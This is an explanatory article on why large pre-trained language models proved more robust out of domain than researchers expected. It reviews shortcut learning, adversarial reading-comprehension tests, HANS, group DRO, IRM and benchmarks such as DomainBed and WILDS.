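# Why the out-of-domain robustness of large pre-trained language models surprised robustness researchers

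## What surprised robustness researchers, and the failures they had seen before

Out-of-domain robustness is a model's ability to keep its accuracy on data from a different source than its training data. It became a concern in language research in the late 2010s. Neural networks trained for one task on one labelled dataset would score near human level on held-out examples from that dataset, but their scores could drop by half on other text, or on the same text with small changes. Many researchers tried to fix this, often with new training algorithms. Meanwhile, other groups were training much larger models on broad collections of text, with no particular task in mind. These models were more robust out of domain, although most of their builders had not been aiming for robustness.

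Percy Liang, a professor of computer science and statistics at Stanford, had studied these failures for several years. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), he said he took up the subject because he and others suspected that deep learning did well on benchmarks but badly in real life. Systems that topped the leaderboards, some with superhuman scores, did fail badly outside their domain. Then in 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of a text, and it "did way more than I could imagine". Liang said he could have kept finding new ways to break systems, but he no longer thought that was the interesting work.

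Liang had told the story earlier in the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), from a Stanford course on language understanding, where he was more exact about what moved him. ELMo and BERT, two pre-trained models from 2018, had raised scores on many benchmarks. He found them impressive, but he would not have founded a research centre because of BERT. GPT-3 was a single model that could answer questions, summarise documents, translate, classify text and reformat dates, picking up each task from its prompt. His interviewer, the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, had a similar experience. Potts tried to break GPT-3, but he thought it performed like a B+ student at formal logic. He said this "really weirded me out", and he changed his mind.

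The recollections of two colleagues from one research group, two to four years later, are weak evidence about GPT-3 itself. Liang describes the model's generality, its ability to do many things nobody had trained it to do, which is different from robustness. A model could handle fifty tasks and still lose half its accuracy on each when the text changed. The two properties are related, since a model that needs no training set for a task has no narrow training domain to fall outside of. But neither man reported a measured score, and neither thought the old problems were solved. In the same 2022 conversation, Liang called himself very pessimistic about robustness guarantees for large models and compared the models to fast, intuitive thinking that sometimes relies on spurious correlations. Potts went further in the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (2023), a conversation with Sam Bowman, a researcher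 at New York University. Potts said that the models of the day handled negation well within a natural story but badly in his exam-like questions, and that he would not trust them to read a legal contract.

The accounts support the smaller claim that people who had seen the earlier failures first-hand, and had good reason to expect more of them, underestimated what a model could learn from a broad range of text.

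### One classifier, two kinds of review

Suppose a company trains a classifier on film reviews labeled positive or negative, then uses it on restaurant reviews. Film reviews held back for testing are *in-domain* because they come from the same source as the training data. The restaurant reviews are *out-of-domain*, which many papers call "out-of-distribution", or OOD. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

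Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the settings θ of the model that make the average error over the *n* training reviews as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a review, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula includes no restaurant reviews. *Algorithmic robustness* means trying to make the model withstand the shift by changing the formula or the training procedure, without changing the film reviews.

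The word "unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review but probably a criticism in a restaurant review. A classifier trained on film reviews that relies on this word is using a *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A review that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier fail, for instance by adding a sentence about another film, is an *adversarial example*.

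The company can start from a network that has already been trained. *Pre-training* means training on a large, broad body of data before anyone has chosen a task, and a *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The company can turn such a model into a review classifier in several ways. In *fine-tuning*, it trains the model further on the labelled film reviews, which changes the model's weights. In *linear probing*, it freezes the model and trains only a final linear layer on top. *In-context learning* changes no weights. The company puts a handful of labelled reviews into the prompt and asks for the label of the next one. In *zero-shot use*, it gives the model an instruction but no labelled reviews.

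The pre-training text may also contain the restaurant reviews used in the test, or close copies of them. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it makes a good score on those reviews weak evidence of robustness.

### What OpenAI's researchers expected from broader data

Some researchers did not expect these narrow failures to continue. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They started from the same failures that occupied Liang, and cited one of his experiments as an example of the erratic behaviour of systems at the time. They suspected that "single task training on single domain datasets" was a major cause, and that robust systems would probably need training and testing across a wide range of domains and tasks. If they were right, the review classifier failed because it was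 trained only on film reviews, rather than because of its formula.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues doubted that the obvious remedy, training on many labelled datasets at once, could scale. For a system meant to generalise across tasks, each dataset with its training objective amounts to one training example. Machine learning systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, so people would have had to build that many datasets by hand. Radford and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 on web pages.

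A year later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the narrowness of fine-tuning data as one reason for doing without fine-tuning. They argued that a model's scope for exploiting spurious correlations grows with its expressiveness and with the narrowness of its training data. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model on one small task combines an expressive model with narrow data. They cited evidence that larger models did not necessarily generalise better out of distribution, and warned that a human-level score on a benchmark may exaggerate a fine-tuned model's grasp of the underlying task. They were hopeful about zero-shot use, which they said offered "potential for robustness" and a way to avoid spurious correlations, except those that are very widespread in the pre-training text.

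The direction of the effect was known by May 2020, but its size could reasonably have surprised a specialist who had judged prompting by GPT-2's results. Brown and colleagues recalled that GPT-2, working from its prompt alone, had correctly answered 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, it had reached an F1 score of 55, more than 35 points behind the best system. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.) GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, reached 81.5 on CoQA from an instruction alone and 85.0 with a few examples in the prompt.

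Brown and colleagues also listed tasks on which GPT-3 still struggled, including ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and the reading-comprehension datasets RACE and QuAC. They looked for contamination and found that it had little effect on most datasets but might have inflated the results on a few.

In April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made a respectable case for the opposite view. It argued that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. Geirhos and colleagues held that systematic biases survive even in data that are both plentiful and varied, so the difference between a million more film reviews and a million pages about everything only partly reconciles the two positions. They based their view on an analysis of how shortcuts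 arise.

### How a model comes to learn a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem in which a small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but the network could use any of several rules, and the researchers narrow down the possibilities.

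Most conceivable rules for telling the stars from the moons are useless. For example, "say star if there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes are white. Training eliminates such rules because they do badly on the training pictures. Some of the surviving rules fit only the particular pictures in the training set and fail on new ones from the same source. This is overfitting, and the usual held-out test detects it. At least three rules do well on both the training pictures and the held-out ones. One uses shape, another uses location, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars.

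The three rules give the same answers on held-out pictures, and give different answers only when the designer breaks the pattern by resizing the objects or moving them to other corners. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing because it had learned to classify the objects by location.

Nothing in the training data favoured shape over location, so the network had no way to infer which rule its makers intended. A classifier trained to separate two classes will learn whatever feature separates them, and doesn't need a fuller notion of what a star is. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this particular shortcut. They also give an example from outside toy problems, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from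 several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

A held-out test, however large, therefore cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. To find one, an experimenter has to construct data on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Several groups did this for language between 2017 and 2019, and "fell apart" refers mostly to their results.

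### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. By 2017 the best system had an F1 of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for humans. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) questioned whether the systems read as well as their scores suggested. A system might just find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take a phrase of the right type from it.

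To find out, they ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but had no bearing on the answer. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they first changed the key words so that it asked about something else, replacing ABC with NBC and domestic with foreign. They then chose a fake answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to make the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. This left up to five usable sentences per question, and they kept the one that led the system under test to give its worst answer.

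With the added sentence, the average F1 of sixteen published models on 1,000 questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and none of the models did well. Jia and Liang found that 96.6% of the wrong answers from the four models they studied most closely came from the added sentence. A cruder attack, which added ten words chosen by automatic search without regard to grammar, lowered the average F1 of those four models to 6.7.

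Part of the drop came from searching for the sentence that hurt most. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, the sixteen models averaged about 47, so roughly three quarters of the drop remained. Human readers went from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentences. The experiment shows which rule the models had learned, but no ordinary encyclopedia contains such sentences, so it doesn't show how often that rule would fail on ordinary text from another source.

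Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by retraining one model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the attack slightly, using different fake answers and putting the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, it scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original model. The retrained model had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, learning to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

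### Labels guessed from half the input

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. SNLI has about half a million sentence pairs and used photograph captions as premises. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was certainly true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was certainly false. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used nearly the same procedure with premises from many kinds of text.

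Natural language inference is about the relation between two sentences, so seeing only one of them should not be enough to do the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

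The clues came from the habits of workers who had to write sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write something certainly true, they made the caption vaguer, so a dog became an animal and a beach became outdoors. Neutral sentences often included a purpose ("to catch a stick") and were longer than the others. Some of these habits may have come from SNLI's instructions, where the worked example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors and included "to catch a stick" in its neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues called the traces of such habits *annotation artifacts*.

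To test whether serious models relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored about 88% on the easy examples and 64% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues and that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, though 72.7% on the hard examples is still far above chance, so the model must have been using the premise too.

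Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem. Gururangan and colleagues noted that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then marks the other two labels, which is a new artifact. Some clues also reflect legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. A classifier could again predict labels from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns of their own. Researchers are still working on countermeasures, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

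### The HANS test, and BERT's failure on it

The systems in those two studies came before BERT or relied little on pre-training. BERT had learned from a large amount of text, by filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence followed another, before researchers fine-tuned it for natural language inference. If broad pre-training were enough to prevent shortcuts, BERT should have avoided them.

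McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with a dataset called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They proposed three shortcuts that a model might learn from MultiNLI. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete grammatical unit within it. All three usually work on MultiNLI because the training set has few examples in which they fail. Even those few are weak counter-evidence, because 133 of the 261 cases against lexical overlap have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can treat them as an exception for the word "not".

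For each heuristic McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. A model that relied on the heuristics would be nearly perfect on one half and nearly always wrong on the other. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's own test. Its results on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, were these:

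| Heuristic | A wrong inference it leads to | MultiNLI training examples for / against | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor, so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced, so the actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran, so the artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

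Three older models without BERT's pre-training mostly did worse, and none did better overall. BERT was right 0% of the time when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

HANS sentences are odd and can be hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, well below the 92% that others had measured for people on MultiNLI, while three trained linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored about the same where the answer was entailment (75%) as where it was not (77%), whereas the heuristics predict far more mistakes where it was not.

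McCoy and colleagues thought BERT most likely had the grammatical information it needed for HANS, but that fine-tuning on MultiNLI had done too little to make it use that information for inference. Earlier work had found that BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires some ability to identify the subject. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is much smaller than BERT's pre-training data, had destroyed that ability. This evidence is indirect, but a second experiment is consistent with their explanation. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, about 8% of its original size, BERT's scores on HANS rose to practically 100%.

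That repair worked unevenly on sentences unlike the added examples. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added examples and tested on those, BERT did well on several of them but scored 0% on passives that support the inference, probably because the added examples still contained many passives that do not. Another group's test of word order used different vocabulary and constructions. In the cases where the overlap heuristic fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

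So pre-training alone had not kept fine-tuned models from relying on shortcuts in their task data. But *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) later reported that GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, did much better on HANS than fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

### Models that did well on unseen genres

Language models before GPT-3 did not always break down outside their training domain, as shown by one of the largest tests of the period, which was designed to detect such failures.

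Bowman, who had led the collection of SNLI, feared that models were memorising facts about dogs, Frisbees and parks, because nearly all of its sentences described everyday photographs. For MultiNLI, he and his colleagues therefore drew premises from ten kinds of English text, including news articles and transcribed phone calls. Five genres supplied the training data. Half of the test came from those five genres and half from the other five, so a gap between a model's scores on the two halves would show how much of what it had learned was specific to the training genres.

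Bowman told the CS224U Podcast that systems did about as well on the unseen genres as on the familiar ones, even systems with very little pre-training. This surprised him, and he still could not say for certain why it happened. The figures that Gururangan and colleagues reported for three models of the time support his account. The first model scored 72.0% on familiar genres and 72.1% on unseen ones, the second 74.1% and 73.1%, and the third 77.0% and 76.5%.

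Bowman guessed that the heuristics the dataset allowed worked in all ten genres. Some evidence in the same paper supports this. The classifier given only the hypothesis scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on unseen ones, so the annotation artifacts were almost as predictive in the unseen genres. That would make sense if the artifacts come from how people write hypotheses on request, because the writers got similar instructions whatever the source of the premise. McCoy and colleagues similarly conjectured that the heuristics they studied came from the crowdsourcing procedure and not from any one genre.

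A change of subject matter therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will fail. Accuracy barely changed between phone calls and news articles, even though they differ in almost every way a reader would notice. It collapsed on HANS, which uses plain sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors, because the shortcut stopped working there. Similarly, the film classifier may do just as well on reviews of novels, where "unpredictable" is still a compliment, without having learned anything more about praise. A model can score well on unfamiliar text because it has learned the task or because its shortcuts also work there, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

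## Training algorithms designed for robustness, and what they achieved

Ordinary training (ERM) favours any feature that lowers the average training error, including shortcuts like those learned by the models that failed on HANS and on Jia and Liang's altered paragraphs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells cows from camels by the green or beige landscape behind them, and so fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

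Suppose that words like "unpredictable" point to the right label in 95% of the film reviews and to the wrong one in the other 5%. Classifier A relies only on these words. Classifier B ignores them and uses the rest of the review, which is harder, so it makes some mistakes in both groups.

| | Error where the shortcut holds (95% of reviews) | Error where it misleads (5%) | Average error | Largest group error |
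|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Classifier B | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

ERM selects A because its error rate is 5%, compared with 8% for B. On restaurant reviews, the words A relies on may mislead it far more often, and B becomes the better classifier once they do so in more than 8% of cases. The optimiser has correctly minimised a formula in which the 5% of misleading cases hardly count, so the obvious remedy was to change the formula.

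### Minimising the error of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over all examples with the average error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In the table above, the highest error rate on any group is 100% for A and 8% for B, so group DRO selects B. The corresponding measure on test data is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the predefined group where the model is least accurate. It is 0% for A and 92% for B.

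Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) takes its name from the more general idea of training for the worst case over a set of possible test distributions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) noted that a very broad set makes a model too pessimistic, because it prepares for distributions that will never occur. The paper therefore restricted the set to mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the formula needs only the maximum loss over groups.

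Someone has to know the shortcut beforehand and mark it in the training data, although the model doesn't see the marks at test time. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues used the link that Gururangan and colleagues had found between contradiction and negation words such as "no" and "never". They split the examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels each had and whether it contained a negation word. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. They also built an image dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting waterbirds mostly onto water backgrounds and landbirds mostly onto land. In a third dataset, CelebA, the task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were rare.

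Group DRO made little difference at first. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and once the training error is close to zero in every group, the average and the maximum are both close to zero, so a model that does well on one formula also does well on the other. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the usual way, had a worst-group test accuracy of 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. Both versions classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, but they generalised poorly to new examples from the small groups.

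Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights much more strongly than usual. Networks restricted in this way can't fit every example, and under ERM their accuracy suffered on the rare groups. Group DRO preserved accuracy on those groups. The table shows each method's best worst-group result from their main comparison.

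| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Average accuracy of the same two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% and 93.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% and 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% and 81.4% |

These are large gains for a loss of one to four points on average. But none of the six negation groups isolates the lexical overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues had found in models trained on the same dataset, so training on these groups does not specifically discourage BERT from using it. A researcher would have to discover and label that shortcut too.

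### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would find the shortcut without anyone specifying it in advance. Their invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, needs training data from several *environments*, such as different places or times. For example, 80% of the cows might stand in green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, whereas the link between cows and the shape of a cow should stay the same. They pointed out that the common practice of pooling and shuffling data destroys the information about how such links differ between environments.

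IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top. It looks for features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ retains the background colour, the best classifier will give it slightly more weight in the second country than in the first, so no single $w$ satisfies the condition.

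A small regression problem in the same paper makes the condition concrete. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, using data from two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction from both quantities puts a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. $X_2$ predicts $Y$ well in both because it is $Y$ with a little noise added. But in a new environment where something else sets $X_2$, the prediction can be wrong by any amount. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both training environments. This rule is less accurate in training, but it is the only one that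 keeps working when $X_2$ changes.

Group DRO doesn't solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under some technical conditions, minimising the largest environment error gives a solution that also fits some weighted average of the environment errors. In the film-review example, reweighting is enough because the data contain a group in which the shortcut misleads, and B has the lower error once that group carries more than 8% of the weight. In the regression problem, $X_2$ is a good clue in both environments, so it remains one in any mixture of the two. Group DRO therefore needs examples that contradict the shortcut, whereas IRM is meant to work with examples in which the shortcut's strength varies.

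The exact IRM problem is very hard to solve, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1, that fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

The gradient measures whether scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment $e$. If it would, the predictor isn't optimal there, and the penalty grows. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) pointed out that the method's main guarantee of invariance in new environments covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

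### Training on the worst allowed perturbation

Adversarial training needs neither groups nor environments. Before each update of the weights, it searches for the small change to the input that raises the loss most, and then trains on the altered input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the designer allows. For images, $S$ usually contains every change that shifts each pixel by too little for a person to notice.

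The method assumes that the designer can specify $S$ in advance. This is difficult for language, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. The designer has to choose a list of edits, such as swapping synonyms or inserting sentences, and the model may learn to withstand little beyond that list. Jia and Liang's attempted fix, which loosely resembled adversarial training, failed in this way.

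### DomainBed: ordinary training, carefully tuned

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of such methods, and most papers reported an improvement over ERM. But the papers used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell which method worked best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Both had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against the special methods.

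DomainBed tests *domain generalisation* by training a network on several domains and testing it on a new one. In one of its seven image datasets, for example, a network can be trained on photographs and other kinds of picture, then tested on recognising the same objects in cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. For each test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

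ERM averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains. CORAL reached 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%, and no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of three ways of choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets they compared, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspected that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures) and careful tuning explained most of this improvement. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers may have been over weak baselines.

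Choosing hyperparameters was a large part of the problem. Somebody who doesn't have the test domain can't pick the setting that does best on it, and usually relies on held-out data from the training domains instead. A shortcut works on those data too, so the old difficulty returns. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with settings chosen on the training domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the test domain, which a real user could not do, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. IRM could therefore find the better rule on a problem that suited it, but the user could not tell which of the twenty networks had found it.

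The DomainBed paper did not claim that the algorithms could never beat ERM. It also questioned whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, when a small labelled set of cartoons would be easy to collect. DomainBed's standard network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, according to *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which reused the set-up. "Ordinary training" in this comparison therefore mostly meant fine-tuning a pre-trained model. The 2021 paper also reported that DomainBed's published code and seeds did not reproduce its published results, because they produced different hyperparameter settings.

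### WILDS: shifts from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications, unlike those in datasets of rotated digits or cartoons. One dataset tests a tumour detector on tissue slides from a new hospital, and another tests an animal-identification model on pictures from cameras in new places. Two of the datasets contain ordinary text, and another contains computer code.

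If a model trained on European wheat fields does badly on North American ones, the North American fields may simply be harder, for instance because the wheat grows more densely. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model, where they could, on a mixture that included data from the test domain, and compared the two models on the same test images. For wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so including data from the test domain recovered most of the lost accuracy.

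They then ran CORAL, IRM and group DRO on the datasets. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, except those for iWildCam, which are F1 scores.

| Dataset and measure | ERM, in-domain | ERM, shifted | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon: star ratings, user at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
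| Py150: code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam: animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW: land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

CivilComments is the exception. There group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, although it remained 22 points below the average accuracy of the ordinary model. CORAL and IRM also gained, but Koh and colleagues traced those gains to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority groups. On the other datasets the special methods did about as well as ERM or worse, sometimes much worse. (The Camelyon17 scores varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the ranking there means little.)

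The exception is consistent with what group DRO minimises, which is the error on the worst training group. In CivilComments, the groups are comments that mention particular demographics. The groups are labelled, and every group in the test set also appears in training, only in different proportions. MultiNLI with its negation groups has the same structure. A new hospital is a different case, because minimising error on the worst *training* hospital doesn't guarantee low error on a hospital outside the training set. Group DRO solved the problem it was designed for, which differs from the problem in most of WILDS. Koh and colleagues made a similar point when they explained why they were still optimistic. They noted that the methods had mostly been developed for other settings, and that WILDS offered many more training domains than earlier benchmarks.

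WILDS doesn't show how often real shifts do harm, because it includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. The shifts that Koh and colleagues examined and left out for lack of a large drop included Amazon reviews from other product categories and later years, and Yelp reviews by other users and from later years. These shifts are similar to the film-review classifier's problem, and the result agrees with what Bowman had found across the genres of MultiNLI. The Amazon gap in the table compares the average user with one near the bottom, and Koh and colleagues saw a similar spread among users whose reviews had been in the training data, so the gap is less alarming than it looks.

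### Effective robustness, and a test of 204 image models

Comparisons like these hide a difficulty in the word "robust" itself. A method can raise out-of-domain accuracy just by producing a better classifier all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method and plotted each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. The points lay almost exactly on a line, once they had stretched the axes. The line gives a baseline, $\beta$, which states how well an ordinary model with a given in-domain accuracy does out of domain. *Effective robustness* is whatever a model achieves above that:

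$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 90% accuracy on film reviews typically get 78% on restaurant reviews, and that those with 94% get 84%. A new training method that yields 90% and 82% has an effective robustness of 4 points, the difference between 82% and the expected 78%. A bigger network that yields 94% and 84% is the better choice for a restaurant website, but it has no effective robustness, because 84% is the accuracy expected of a classifier that gets 94% on film reviews.

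A model can also have high effective robustness because it is inaccurate everywhere, since its accuracy then can't fall much out of domain. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, the change in out-of-domain accuracy when a method is applied to an existing model. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

Their full test covered 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, and 86 of the models had some protection, such as adversarial training or unusual data augmentation. Many of the protections worked against the artificial changes they were meant for, such as added noise or blur, but the gains did not reliably carry over to natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure, a model's effective robustness correlated only weakly with its robustness to image corruptions (0.24) and had almost no correlation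 with its robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05).

Adversarially trained models did better on video. Taori and colleagues took a frame that a model could classify and checked the neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to a person but can change a model's answer. On one video dataset, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, however, meaning they were less accurate on the difficult frames than their counterparts without adversarial training. Results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points there. DeepAugment, a form of data augmentation, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points when combined with another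 form.

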